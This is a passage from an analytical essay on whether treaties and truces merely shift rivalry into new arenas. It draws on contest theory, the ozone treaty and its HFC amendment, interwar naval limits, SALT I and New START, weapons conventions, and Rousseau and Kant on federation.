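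Firms can use the same threat to keep rivals out of a new arena. Byford and Gans (2014), in *Collusion at the Extensive Margin*, extended Bernheim and Whinston's model to let firms enter and leave markets. They found that firms can collude by staying out of each other's territory. Such an agreement can prevent displacement, but only into arenas that both sides already know about.

Linking truces makes mistakes more damaging. Ivaldi and colleagues describe firms that cannot tell whether they lost sales to a cheating rival or to bad luck. To deter cheating, these firms have to start a price war after any bad period, even when nobody has cheated. If B has promised to retaliate everywhere, one false alarm ends every truce at once. False alarms are most likely in new arenas, where neither side yet knows what behaviour is normal.

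### How a changing environment can use up the prize

These calculations take the yearly cost of competing as given, but change can also raise that cost. In *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests*, Deng, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied contests in which two equal rivals fight a series of battles and the overall record decides who gets the prize. Examples include American presidential primaries and lawsuits that run through several courts.

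In most such contests, an early lead discourages both sides. In a best-of-three contest for a prize of 100, where each battle is a Tullock lottery with r = 1, the rivals spend a total of 33 on the first battle. The loser must then win twice in a row, and as in other lopsided contests, both sides spend less, a total of 19 on the second battle. If the loser of the first battle wins the second, which happens one time in four, the rivals are level and spend a total of 50 on the third. On average they spend 64 in all, compared with 75 in the version from the second section, where they commit their spending to all three arenas at once.

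A longer contest gives rivals more battles to spend on, but it also puts the prize further off, which weakens the reason to spend now. Deng and colleagues worked out the combined effect in a tug-of-war, where a rival wins by getting a fixed number of battles ahead. Total spending stayed below the prize by at least a fixed share, however large the required lead. This is because each battle has a lasting effect. A win in the first counts as much toward the final result as a win in the fiftieth, so a rival who gets well ahead tends to stay ahead and the other gives up. The same is true of any contest in which only the number of wins matters and not their order.

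The result changes when leads don't last. Suppose the prize goes to the first rival to win many battles in a row. A single defeat wipes out the leader's streak, so the other side always has a reason to keep fighting. As the required streak gets longer, total spending approaches the full value of the prize.

Deng and colleagues proved that spending comes close to the whole prize only if each rival will almost certainly be in a nearly hopeless position at some point before the contest ends. This condition is also sufficient. Until a rival reaches that position, it has only spent money, because the prize comes at the end. From then on it can expect almost nothing, so the contest is worth almost nothing to it at the start. If this is true of both rivals, together they must expect to spend nearly as much as the prize is worth.

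The main application, the iterated incumbency contest, describes competition in a changing environment. A coin toss makes one rival the incumbent and the other the challenger. In each round, a shock such as a new technology may reopen the contest for the lead. If it does, the two compete again, with the incumbent at an advantage. Otherwise, the incumbent stays in place. Whoever is the incumbent after the last round gets the prize.

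Suppose the challenger needs to win two lotteries in a row to take the lead and the incumbent needs to win only one. The challenger then succeeds in one upheaval out of eight. Total spending depends on how many upheavals the rivals face.

| Upheavals before the prize is awarded | Expected total spending, with a prize of 100 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 31 |
| 3 | 65 |
| 5 | 80 |
| 10 | 90 |
| Very many | 91 |

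With a single upheaval, the incumbent's advantage keeps spending low. When many upheavals remain, the incumbent has to defend the lead repeatedly and the challenger always has another chance. If the challenger needs three wins in a row, the limit rises to 99.8, although it takes far more upheavals to get near it. Deng and colleagues proved that spending approaches the whole prize as the incumbent's advantage and the number of rounds increase.

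The paper gives Nokia, Kodak and Blockbuster as examples of leaders that lost their advantage when technology changed. The model probably overstates the waste in such cases. It has a single prize, awarded at the end, whereas Nokia earned profits throughout its years in the lead. A leader that earns income along the way can make a large net gain even if it later falls into a hopeless position, so the short proof no longer applies. The model also counts all effort as a loss, including research that gives customers better phones. Its shocks arrive at random, so rivals cannot invest to cause one.

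The model does not include truces. Its rivals choose based only on who is ahead and how much of the contest remains, so they cannot reward restraint or punish a breach. The model therefore shows how much a truce could save in a changing environment, but not whether one would last. With ten upheavals to come, each rival expects to gain about 5 on average by competing, but could get 50 by agreeing to split the prize.

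In this example, the incumbent does better to accept an even split, which gives it 50, unless the contest is nearly over. Its position is worth 67 with one upheaval left, but only 46 with two. When rivals expect more upheavals, they have less reason to keep a truce, but they can find it easier to agree on one because the current leader can't count on staying ahead.

### Truces that work part of the time

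New arenas may open so often that negotiators never catch up. As a simple illustration, suppose a new arena opens every T years and makes the previous one irrelevant, and the rivals need L years to agree on a truce for it. They compete for the first L years and hold back for the rest. Truces then cover a share 1 − L/T of the time, or none of it if L is at least as long as T.

In the repeated game, a truce raises each rival's payoff from 1 to 3 a year. The table ignores discounting and assumes that each agreement takes five years to reach and costs each rival 1 in negotiators' time and inspections.

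| Years between new arenas (T) | Share of the time under a truce | Gain for each rival per arena | Gain after the cost of the agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 75% | 30 | 29 |
| 10 | 50% | 10 | 9 |
| 6 | 17% | 2 | 1 |
| 5 or less | 0% | 0 | −1 |

Even when T is 6 and the rivals compete for five years out of six, each is better off for having signed the truce, because it saves more than it costs to arrange. A truce can therefore be worthwhile without ending the rivalry. One that saves a great deal in a single year can be better than one that saves a small amount over twenty years.

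Faster negotiation helps most when arenas change quickly. Cutting L from 5 years to 2.5 raises coverage from 75 to 88 percent when T is 20, and from 17 to 58 percent when T is 6.

The bottom row is too pessimistic, because new arenas don't arrive on a regular schedule. If they arrive at random, once every five years on average, some will last much longer than five years, and a truce that takes five years to negotiate will cover the newest arena about 37 percent of the time. Old arenas also rarely become irrelevant. Armies still use artillery, for instance, so a limit on artillery would keep some of its value after missiles were invented.

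### The ozone treaty and its substitutes

Negotiators cannot list arenas that don't exist yet, though some arms treaties have tried to cover future weapons in general terms. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 instead gives its members a way to update their agreement. It limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. The best known are chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once used in refrigerators and spray cans. Each country gained from using a cheap chemical, whatever the others did, and all shared the damage. These incentives resembled those in the payoff table, although countries did not use CFCs to get ahead of one another.

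Article 2 of the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) lets members tighten limits on chemicals the treaty already covers. They must first seek consensus. If that fails, they can decide by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both the developing countries and the other countries voting. The decision binds every member, including those that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after the official notice.

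Members have used this procedure repeatedly, and it is fast. Two sets of changes each took effect about eight months after members agreed on them. Members agreed on one set in London on 29 June 1990, and it came into force on 7 March 1991, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). The United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996) reports that members adopted a later set on 7 December 1995 and that it took effect on 5 August 1996.

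The treaty also makes some kinds of displacement harmless. It sets limits for groups of chemicals rather than for each chemical separately, and weights each chemical by the damage it does. If a country switches to a chemical in the same group that is twice as harmful, it uses up its allowance twice as fast. The members can update these weights by the same quick procedure.

Chemicals outside the treaty's groups were harder to deal with. As countries phased out CFCs and a related group of chemicals, manufacturers turned to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not deplete ozone but strongly warm the climate. The Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that by 2016 HFC use was growing by 10 to 15 percent a year, mainly because of this switch and the growing number of cooling appliances.

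To add HFCs, the members had to amend the treaty, and an amendment binds only the countries that ratify it. They agreed on one in Kigali, Rwanda, in October 2016, after seven years of detailed negotiations. Its first limits took effect in 2019, 23 years after the 1996 deadline for developed countries to stop consuming CFCs, apart from essential uses. Most of those 23 years passed before the detailed talks began. Agreement takes longer when rivals need years to accept that a new arena is a problem, and here the problem lay outside the treaty's original purpose.

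The Kigali Amendment has started to work. According to the Ozone Secretariat, world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024. By October 2026, 175 of the treaty's 198 members had ratified the amendment. Most developed countries must cut their HFC use by 85 percent by 2036, and developing countries have until the 2040s to cut theirs by 80 or 85 percent. The Secretariat expects the amendment to prevent emissions equivalent to more than 80 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide by 2050, and up to 0.5°C of warming by 2100.

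Displacement did not cancel the original gain either. The Ozone Secretariat reports that countries have phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances. CFCs also warm the climate, so some of the warming from HFCs replaced warming that CFCs would have caused. This case does not fit the strong form of the displacement argument, although the weak form describes the rise of HFCs well.

Linked punishment helped bring countries into the treaty. Ivaldi and colleagues point out that a threat works only if carrying it out is in the punisher's interest. A country that responded to other countries' CFC emissions by releasing more of its own would have harmed itself by damaging the ozone layer. The Protocol restricts trade instead. From 1990, members had to ban imports of the main controlled chemicals from countries outside the treaty, and from 1993 they had to ban exports to them. A member that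 has not accepted the controls on a particular chemical counts as an outsider for that chemical. A country outside the treaty can still trade with members if they find that it meets the treaty's limits.

The treaty also pays poorer countries to comply, and the payments have to continue as the list of chemicals grows. allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reports that an expert panel estimated that $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion would be needed for 2027 to 2029. In November 2026 the members agreed on $695 million, including $335 million left over from earlier years. At the same meeting they could not agree on new stations to monitor the atmosphere or on measures against illegal trade. They have yet to explain why measured levels of HFC-23, a very potent by-product of chemical manufacturing, do not match the emissions that countries report. Repeated-game theory suggests this mismatch could weaken the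 treaty, because an agreement is harder to keep when members cannot tell who is breaking it.

The ozone treaty had an advantage that many truces lack, which is that a harmless substitute for the banned chemicals can solve the problem for good. Refrigerators and cool buildings are just as useful to a country if its neighbours have them too. There is no such substitute when a country wants a stronger navy than its neighbour's, because any new weapon that gives it an edge will also give the neighbour a reason to respond.

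## What happened to arms races after the weapons treaties?

The United States, Britain and Japan fought on the same side in the First World War but came out of it planning huge new fleets, aimed largely at one another. In November 1921 the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by proposing that the three countries scrap 66 capital ships (battleships and the faster, more lightly armoured battlecruisers). The ships totalled almost 1.9 million tons and included both old and unfinished ones.

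The treaty of 6 February 1922, which France and Italy also signed, kept most of Hughes's list. It set the five navies' capital ship tonnage in the ratio 5:5:3:1.75:1.75, with the United States and Britain level and Japan third. New capital ships could not exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns above 16 inches, and with a few exceptions no navy could start building one for ten years. Two days after the signing, the American navy struck the battleship *Washington* from its register. It had launched the ship five months earlier, and in 1924 it sank the unfinished hull as a target.

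### The cruisers that followed

The treaty limited the size of cruisers to 10,000 tons and their guns to 8 inches, but did not limit their number. All five navies soon began building cruisers of the maximum size. Britain, the United States and Japan met in Geneva in 1927 to limit cruisers, but failed. The American political scientist Samuel Huntington (1958) argues in *Arms Races* that cruisers were harder to limit than battleships partly because Britain set its battleship numbers by comparison with its rivals, but claimed an absolute need for cruisers because of the nature of its empire. In 1929 the US Congress authorized 15 more cruisers.

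The London treaty of April 1930 closed this gap after eight years. It allowed the United States 18 heavy cruisers, Britain 15 and Japan 12, limited the three navies' smaller warships and submarines, and extended the pause in battleship building to the end of 1936. Competition then moved again, on a smaller scale, to "light" cruisers. Because the treaty defined heavy cruisers by their guns, Japan and the United States designed light cruisers that were nearly as big, with fifteen guns of about 6 inches. Japan later fitted four of its ships with 8-inch guns instead.

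Naval budgets give a rough idea of how much of the arms race continued after the treaties. The figures below are in millions, rounded to the nearest five, and are not adjusted for price changes.

| | 1921 | 1923 | 1930 | 1936 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States (dollars) | 650 | 335 | 375 | 530 |
| Britain (pounds) | 80 | 55 | 55 | 80 |
| Japan (yen) | 485 | 275 | 240 | 565 |

The treaty did not cause the whole fall in naval spending. The American navy had spent $2 billion in 1919 and was still shrinking to its peacetime size, and Congress was losing interest in paying for the battleships. But if navies had spent the savings on cruisers, spending should have climbed back over the 1920s. American naval spending rose by only about 12 percent between 1923 and 1930, and Japanese naval spending fell. Britain did not shift the savings to its army and air force either, since it spent about £110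 million on all three services in 1922–23 and slightly less ten years later.

Tonnage figures also suggest that heavy cruisers did not make up for the cuts in capital ships. Hughes had offered to scrap fifteen unfinished American capital ships totaling 618,000 tons. The navy eventually completed two of them and turned two more into aircraft carriers, so it abandoned about 466,000 tons. The London treaty allowed the three biggest navies a combined 435,000 tons of heavy cruisers. The United States alone therefore gave up more tonnage than all three were allowed in heavy cruisers, some of which they would have built without a treaty. Cruisers couldn't match battleships in combat, so they were a poor substitute, much as red tape is a clumsy substitute for a tariff.

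Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it was leaving the Washington treaty, which ended two years later. In 1937 it began building the *Yamato*, a battleship of about 64,000 tons. In Huntington's explanation, Japan left for political reasons that had little to do with cruisers. It had lived with its lower ratio for more than a decade, until officers and politicians who found the ratio intolerable took over the government.

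The treaty shrank the arms race and redirected part of it, and the race resumed when one side withdrew. The treaty did more than delay the race, because the battleships cancelled in 1922 were never built and the navies kept the savings. For about fourteen years, naval effort stayed well below its old level with no matching rise elsewhere. This is hard to reconcile with the strong form of the displacement argument, unless displacement can take a very long time.

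The kind of weapon matters in an arms race as well as the money spent. A small share of the effort moved into aircraft carriers, which turned out to be the more dangerous weapon. The treaty let navies convert some of their condemned hulls into carriers, and Japan converted the *Akagi* and the *Kaga*, which both took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor.

### Huntington's case for moving the race

Huntington wrote that disarmament agreements seldom disarm anyone. He argued that they take certain areas out of the competition and "thereby direct that competition into other channels." He also thought the narrowest agreements were the easiest to reach, especially on weapons that no longer mattered much, and he attributed part of the success at Washington to a feeling that the battleship had passed its peak.

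Unlike most people who make the argument, he thought moving the competition could be a good thing, depending on whether the rivals were racing in numbers or in quality. In a race in numbers, each side piles up more of the same weapon, and the richer or more determined side eventually gets a lead the other can't close. Meanwhile, both sides take more and more from the civilian economy, and governments stir up hatred of the enemy to justify it, until war may look better than continuing the race.

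In a race in quality, the contest restarts each time new weapons replace old ones. When Britain launched the *Dreadnought*, a battleship that made all earlier ones obsolete, it had to write off 75 warships by one expert's count, while Germany wrote off 28. Huntington expected such races to keep rivals roughly equal, because scientists working on the same problem tend to solve it at about the same time. The Soviet Union, for example, tested a hydrogen weapon only ten months after the United States. He also thought races in quality cost less than races in quantity. British naval spending fell from £12.8 million in 1859 to under £11 million in 1867, as ironclads replaced wooden ships, and from £35.5 million to £32.2 million in the five years around the *Dreadnought*.

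He therefore advised limiting numbers but not technology. He warned that a ban on long-range missiles might be "disastrous" if it led to a race in aircraft and bases.

The evidence on cost is weaker than it looks because his second period ends in 1908–09, just before Britain, alarmed by German shipbuilding, ordered four extra Dreadnoughts. By 1913–14 the British navy was spending almost £49 million. A bigger problem is that equal rivals can still be in danger if the new weapon rewards whoever strikes first. The next major treaty to limit weapon numbers ran into this problem.

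### SALT I and the missiles with several warheads

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks between the United States and the Soviet Union produced two agreements in May 1972, together called SALT I. One restricted defences against missiles. The other set a five-year freeze on the number of launchers for long-range missiles on land and in submarines, but did not limit how many warheads each missile could carry.

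By then the United States had missiles that could send several warheads to separate targets, which reduced the number of missiles needed for a first strike. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles in silos and an attacker needs two warheads to be confident of destroying one silo. With one warhead per missile, the attacker would need 2,000 missiles. With three, it would need only 667 and would have 333 left over. Each side then has more reason to fear an attack and to fire early in a crisis.

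The Pentagon's estimates at the time show how many long-range nuclear warheads and bombs each side had.

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 4,000 | 1,800 |
| 1972 | 5,700 | 2,500 |
| 1975 | 8,500 | 2,500 |
| 1980 | 9,200 | 6,000 |

SALT I left the American programme more or less where it was, though critics of arms control often cite this growth in warheads as a clear case of displacement caused by the freeze on launchers. The United States stopped adding launchers in 1967 and, according to editors' comments in a 1987 reprint of Huntington's article, first deployed the new missiles in 1970, both before the treaty. Its warhead total grew by about 850 a year in the two years before SALT I and by about 930 a year in the three years after.

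The Soviet case is less clear. Soviet forces deployed such missiles only after the treaty, and a country that can't build more launchers has an obvious reason to put more warheads on each one. But Soviet leaders also wanted to catch up with the United States and would surely have copied the weapon without the treaty. Some of their extra warheads were probably displacement, but nobody has a good way to estimate how many.

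A government may even sign a treaty because it expects competition to shift elsewhere. In *The Purposes of Arms Control*, Maurer (2018) argues that states negotiate to disarm, to make war less likely or to gain an advantage, and that the Nixon administration pursued all three aims in the treaty on missile defences. The freeze on launchers can also be read as an attempt to gain an advantage. The Soviet Union was adding launchers quickly, while the United States led in fitting several warheads to a single missile, so the freeze stopped the part of the race that the Americans were losing.

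Treaties eventually limited warheads, the new area of competition that SALT I had left open, but this took 19 years. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* lists the successive limits on each side's deployed long-range warheads as 6,000 under the START treaty of 1991, 2,200 under a treaty of 2002 and 1,550 under New START, signed in 2010. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, the world's total stock of nuclear warheads fell from 70,000 in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000. The end of the Cold War had a lot to do with the decline, and the American and Soviet presidents withdrew thousands of shorter-range weapons in 1991 without any treaty. Wolfsthal (2020), in *Why Arms Control?*, claims only that the agreements "arguably" kept the race from getting worse.

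### Why treaties limit what is easy to see

SALT I limited launchers partly because satellites could count silos but could not see inside a missile. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) build a general theory on this kind of problem. They argue that states sign so few treaties because an inspector who checks for forbidden weapons also learns where the permitted ones are and how to attack them. Without that danger, a state could ease fears of cheating by letting the other side look.

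In their model, a state, B, may arm in secret while a rival, A, watches it. Take a simplified version with invented numbers, in which B can try each year to build a forbidden weapon at a cost of 2. It has a 10 percent chance of success, and success is worth 100, so a year of cheating is worth 8 on average. If B succeeds, or if A catches it trying, B loses the benefits of the treaty, worth 20. B will therefore comply only if cheating carries at least a 40 percent chance of losing them. Success reveals the cheating and happens 10 percent of the time, so A has to catch at least a third of the failed attempts. If the weapon were worth 200, A would have to catch 89 percent of them.

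That is the minimum monitoring a treaty needs. There is also a maximum, because if A learns too much, it would rather attack, or build the right weapons to beat B, than keep the treaty. Suppose A reaches that point when it can catch 60 percent of failed attempts. The first treaty can then work with any inspections that catch between 33 and 60 percent. The second can't work with any level of inspection, even though both sides would be better off under it.

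Between the wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces, which were harder to monitor. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty was confident of hearing about any new one. Without inspectors, it was much harder to tell a bomber factory from an airliner factory, or a reservist from a civilian. Britain refused inspectors because it feared they would reveal how few supplies it had, and so show France that a British promise of help was worth little. The United States worried about what Japan would learn about American defences in the Philippines.

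Iraq is the starkest example. It had given up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors at Saddam Hussein's palaces and his security service's offices. Weapons might have been hidden at these sites, but inspections there could also have shown the United States how to overthrow Saddam. The Americans were trying to have him overthrown and had put spies on earlier inspection teams. They took the obstruction as a sign of guilt and invaded in 2003.

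Better-designed inspections can verify compliance while exposing fewer secrets. In the early 1980s the United States asked for inspections anywhere and at any time to enforce a ban on medium-range missiles, then realized that it could not accept them on its own soil. Negotiators of the 1987 treaty, which abolished all land-based missiles of this kind, settled for access to one missile factory on each side. At the Soviet factory, inspectors could use a sensor to check whether a departing missile was of the banned type without learning the details of other missiles.

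Coe and Vaynman's theory of why arms treaties are rare also bears on where states direct their effort after signing one. If states can limit only what they can watch safely, the areas of competition left open will tend to be the hidden ones, which are also the hardest to bring into a later treaty. The theory leaves out other obstacles. In 1927, Britain and the United States could count each other's cruisers but still could not agree on how many each should have.

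### Banning a weapon by its purpose

The naval treaties and SALT I limited things that negotiators could name and measure. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans germs and toxins according to their purpose. Members promise never to develop, produce or keep them in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification, whatever their origin or method of production. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 applies a similar test to toxic chemicals.

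A laboratory may therefore keep a few grams of anthrax to test a vaccine, but an army may not keep a tonne of it. The clause names no particular germ, so it already covers a germ first engineered in 2040, without an amendment. For biological weapons, this removes one premise of the displacement argument, that there is another arena the truce doesn't cover.

Soviet chemists developed Novichok nerve agents in secret, and the 1993 convention's lists of chemicals did not include them. When attackers used one against a former Russian spy in Salisbury, England, in 2018, it was already legally a chemical weapon under the convention's general clause. The lists still matter because they determine which chemicals countries must declare and open to routine inspection. Members added Novichoks to the lists in 2019.

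However, a purpose is much harder to observe than a battleship, and the biological convention has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it in 1972 and within about two years set up Biopreparat, an organization that posed as a civilian drug and vaccine business. Biopreparat eventually employed tens of thousands of people, and the wider Soviet programme turned anthrax, plague and smallpox into weapons. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The government blamed bad meat, and only in 1992 did Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admit that the military was responsible.

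This was cheating on a huge scale rather than displacement. The United States had given up its own biological weapons in 1969, so the case resembles the corner of the first section's payoff table where one rival competes while the other holds back. Attempts to add inspections have since failed for the reasons Coe and Vaynman would expect. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection plan, arguing that it would put defence research and company secrets at risk and still miss cheats.

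The chemical convention does have inspectors, and its record is better. By July 2023 its members had destroyed all their declared stocks, more than 72,000 tonnes. Syria went on using chemical weapons after it joined in 2013, and the Salisbury attack shows that Russia had not declared everything. Even so, most countries that once had large stocks no longer do, and there is no sign that they replaced them with new poisons the treaty doesn't cover.

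Rivals may not have needed a new way to compete after giving up biological weapons. When Richard Nixon renounced them, the United States already had thousands of nuclear weapons, and many officers thought biological weapons were too slow and unpredictable to be very useful in battle. This fits Huntington's rule that states agree most easily about what matters least. A treaty clause that defines banned weapons by their purpose might be much harder to get for a weapon that generals badly wanted.

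### Nuclear forces after New START

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. When it expired on 5 February 2026, the two countries had no treaty limit on these weapons for the first time since 1972 (Federation of American Scientists, *The Aftermath*).

New START's limits had mostly held, even after Russia suspended its part in the treaty in 2023 and stopped sharing data. The United States concluded that Russia might have gone slightly over the warhead limit for parts of 2024. It still had high confidence that there had been no large-scale breach, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*. In September 2025 Vladimir Putin offered to keep to the limits for another year if the United States did the same, but the American government never formally replied. The day after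 the treaty expired, Thomas DiNanno, the American official responsible for arms control, said that a treaty with "only one nuclear power" was inappropriate in 2026, RFE/RL reported. He had in mind China, which has been expanding its forces and has never accepted a limit on them.

New START left out some weapons, and Russia worked on them while the treaty was in force. *Future of Arms Control In Its Past*, from the American defence research institute CSBA, mentions shorter-range nuclear weapons and the "exotic" new ones that Putin had announced, including a nuclear-powered torpedo and cruise missile. When Putin unveiled the exotic weapons in 2018, he called them an answer to American missile defences, which the United States had been free to build since it left the 1972 treaty limiting them. By that account, Russia developed these weapons more because the 1972 treaty ended than because New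 START limited others, even though they look like displacement.

If the truce held back an arms race that both sides wanted to run, warhead numbers should rise now that it has expired. The Federation of American Scientists estimates how many warheads and bombs each country could add to its existing forces.

| | Land-based missiles | Submarines | Bombers |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | up to 400 | 400–500 | up to 800 |
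| Russia | about 400 | 200–300 | hundreds |

Crews could load the bombers within days or weeks, but loading the American submarines would take many months because each has to return to port. If both countries loaded as many weapons as they could, their deployed arsenals would nearly double. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START for the United States, warned the Senate that Russia could quickly pull ahead in such a race, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*.

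No rapid buildup was visible by autumn 2026. In October, Balzer still argued in *A Note on Uploading Nuclear Warheads* that the Trump administration should add warheads, which suggests that it had not yet done so in significant numbers. But the Pentagon has plans for shorter-range nuclear weapons, which New START never limited, according to the Arms Control Association's *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (2026).

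On 19 November, Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and declared that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) notes that they announced no arms control talks, and that China still refuses three-way cuts because its arsenal is much smaller than those of the United States and Russia.

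Ten months without New START's limits is too short a time to show how much the treaty was restraining the United States and Russia. Both countries had planned their forces on the assumption that the limits would last, and their factories and shipyards are already behind schedule. Slow growth in 2026 could mean that neither wants more warheads, in which case the treaty was restraining very little, or only that neither is ready to add them.

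### The races that nobody remembers

The examples in this section are a poor sample because they are the famous ones. Historians write far more about Japan's withdrawal and the Soviet germ factories than about the Rush–Bagot agreement of 1817, which limited British and American warships on the Great Lakes to a handful of small vessels. Neither country ever kept a large fleet there again.

Huntington's list has a similar bias because he set out to study arms races and so left out those that never started. He counted 13 between 1840 and 1958. The 1987 editors reckoned that of the twelve that were over, five had ended in war, four had petered out and three had ended in treaties. Two of those treaties were the Washington and London agreements. In the third, Argentina and Chile ended a twelve-year race in 1902 because neither could afford it, and also agreed to arbitrate their border. A few years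 later Brazil ordered Dreadnoughts, and Argentina and then Chile ordered their own. Whether the 1902 treaty counts as a success therefore depends on whether it only had to end that race or also had to keep the signatories from arming again.

Some treaties ban military competition in places it has not yet reached. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 bans military bases in Antarctica, and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans nuclear weapons in orbit. Such treaties are easy to agree on because nobody has to scrap anything. But the absence of competition is weak evidence that a treaty prevented it. Weapons in orbit would have been expensive and hard to control, and the superpowers might well have decided against them even without a treaty.

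Sceptics see a bias in the other direction. The strategist Colin Gray argued that rivals can get a treaty only when they don't need one. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) draws on his book *House of Cards* in an attack on arms control. If Gray is right, the treaties on record were mostly between rivals whose relations were already improving, and a fall in spending afterwards is weak evidence that the treaty worked. Britain and the United States fit this description well in 1930. The United States and the Soviet Union fit it less well in 1972, since they went on to add thousands of warheads.

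Both biases matter more for the weak form of the displacement argument than for the strong form, because a single good exception refutes the strong form no matter how it was found. The biases are also hard to correct, because that would require comparing rivals who signed a treaty with rivals who never did, and the second group is much harder to list.

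## Would only a world authority end the sequence?

Britain, Japan and the United States had to bargain over cruisers because no government had authority over all three. Two shipyards in the same country could take a dispute to court, and the police would enforce the ruling. The upward version of the displacement argument starts from this contrast. If every peace among small groups creates larger groups that fight, only an authority over the whole world could end the sequence.

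### Rousseau on private and national wars

In 1756 Rousseau summarized and criticized a peace plan by the Abbé de Saint-Pierre, a French churchman who had proposed a European federation about forty years earlier. Rousseau's *A Lasting Peace* begins by observing that people live under law with their fellow citizens but in a state of nature with everyone else. By forming states, they took precautions against private wars "only to kindle national wars a thousand times more terrible." Governments also neglected their people's welfare because defence took so much of their effort.

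Saint-Pierre wanted Europe's rulers to submit their disputes to a permanent assembly, backed by a common army. Rousseau thought this federation would work so well that, if it existed for a single day, it would last for ever. He thought its members would cut their military spending, trade freely and do all they could to defend it. But he was sure they would never create it.

Rousseau argued that peace would benefit every state, but that rulers who want more power than their neighbours value only gains their neighbours don't share. He also thought that war abroad and tyranny at home support each other, since war gives a ruler an excuse for heavy taxes and a large army. A federation that protected rulers against rebellion would also have to protect subjects against their rulers, and he thought no ruler would accept that.

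Force was the only remaining way to create a federation. Rousseau admired an earlier plan by King Henry IV of France, who prepared one by promising each ally something it wanted, such as Milan for the Duke of Savoy and freedom for the Dutch. All of them hoped to humble the Habsburgs, the dynasty that ruled Spain and Austria. By Rousseau's account, the most promising attempt at a lasting peace began as an alliance for a large war. He ended by doubting whether anyone should want a federation that could come only through revolution, since it might immediately do more harm than it would prevent over centuries.

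The translator C. E. Vaughan, introducing *Rousseau on War* (1917) during the First World War, thought the common army was the plan's weak point. Its soldiers would come from the member states, and Vaughan saw no chance that they would fight their own countrymen to enforce a ruling. Vaughan also recalls that someone once asked Rousseau whether nations would keep fighting after kings had stopped. Rousseau hoped they would fight much less, because they would fight only for large and real interests. But Vaughan thought the war had shown that whole nations could be as reckless as kings.

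### Kant's reply

Immanuel Kant, the German philosopher, agreed that states live in a state of nature, but argued in a 1784 essay that devastation, exhaustion and the constant cost of preparing for war would eventually drive them to form a federation. He thought they could have taken this step through reason, without so much misery. In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), he called for a league of free states and rejected a single world government. He feared that laws would lose their force over so large a territory, and that a universal despotism would end in anarchy.

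If wars grow more terrible, as Rousseau said, states have more reason to prevent the next one. The dates of the main international bodies fit Kant's account. Governments founded the League of Nations after the First World War and the United Nations after the Second, and in 1952 six European countries put their coal and steel under a common authority. But the League could not stop Japanese, Italian or German aggression in the 1930s, and each of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council can veto action against itself.

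The European Union is better evidence for Kant. France and Germany fought three major wars between 1870 and 1945 and have fought none since. The American alliance and a shared fear of the Soviet Union also helped keep that peace, much as fear of the Habsburgs held Henry's allies together.

Kant's mechanism needs survivors who can learn from a war. A nuclear war might be terrible enough to persuade everyone to form a federation, yet leave too few working governments to do so.

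### Peace within bodies and colonies

Living things went through a similar sequence long before there were states. In *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995), the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry described how genes joined to form chromosomes, cells joined to form animals and plants, and some animals formed colonies. Each time, units that had reproduced alone began to reproduce as parts of a larger whole. This arrangement could last only if something kept the parts from competing with one another.

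The solution was often to change how the prize is allotted. An animal carries two copies of most genes, and each copy normally gets into half of its sperm or eggs, so neither gains by competing with the other, just as nobody gains by lobbying for a licence that a city awards by lottery. The cells of a body also have little to compete for, because nearly all descend from one fertilized egg and share its genes, and only sperm or eggs can pass those genes on. Honeybees rely more on policing. Workers eat most of the eggs that other workers lay, so almost all the males in a colony are the queen's sons.

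These arrangements sometimes fail. In cancer, some cells multiply at the expense of the rest, and certain mouse genes disable sperm that carry the other copy. But most animals live long enough to breed, and cooperation among their cells prevents a lot of waste even though the animals still compete with one another.

Argentine ants give an idea of how much harm rivalry between very large groups can do. In California they have formed colonies that stretch for hundreds of kilometres, and workers from distant nests of the same colony don't fight. The biologist Mark Moffett has estimated that more than a million ants die every month in border fighting near San Diego, where the largest colony meets its rivals. That is a tiny share of the largest colony, which has many billions of ants, and most of them never come near a border. The colonies' success also harms other species, because Argentine ants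 drive out most of the native ants they meet.

Biology therefore supports the claim that rivalry reappears between groups, but not that it is always as wasteful as before. The losses have no built-in tendency to shrink either, because natural selection favours a group that outdoes its neighbours, however much the contest harms them all.

### Did larger states bring larger losses?

The American sociologist Charles Tilly argued in *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990) that European rulers pacified their own territories largely to fight one another. They disarmed nobles and bandits, then built administrations to tax the population and pay for armies. Rulers who did this badly lost land to those who did it well, and the hundreds of states and statelets of 1490 gave way to about thirty. Peter Turchin, a scientist who studies long-run history, extends the argument to the last 10,000 years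 in *Ultrasociety* (2016), arguing that war favoured societies that could get large numbers of strangers to cooperate.

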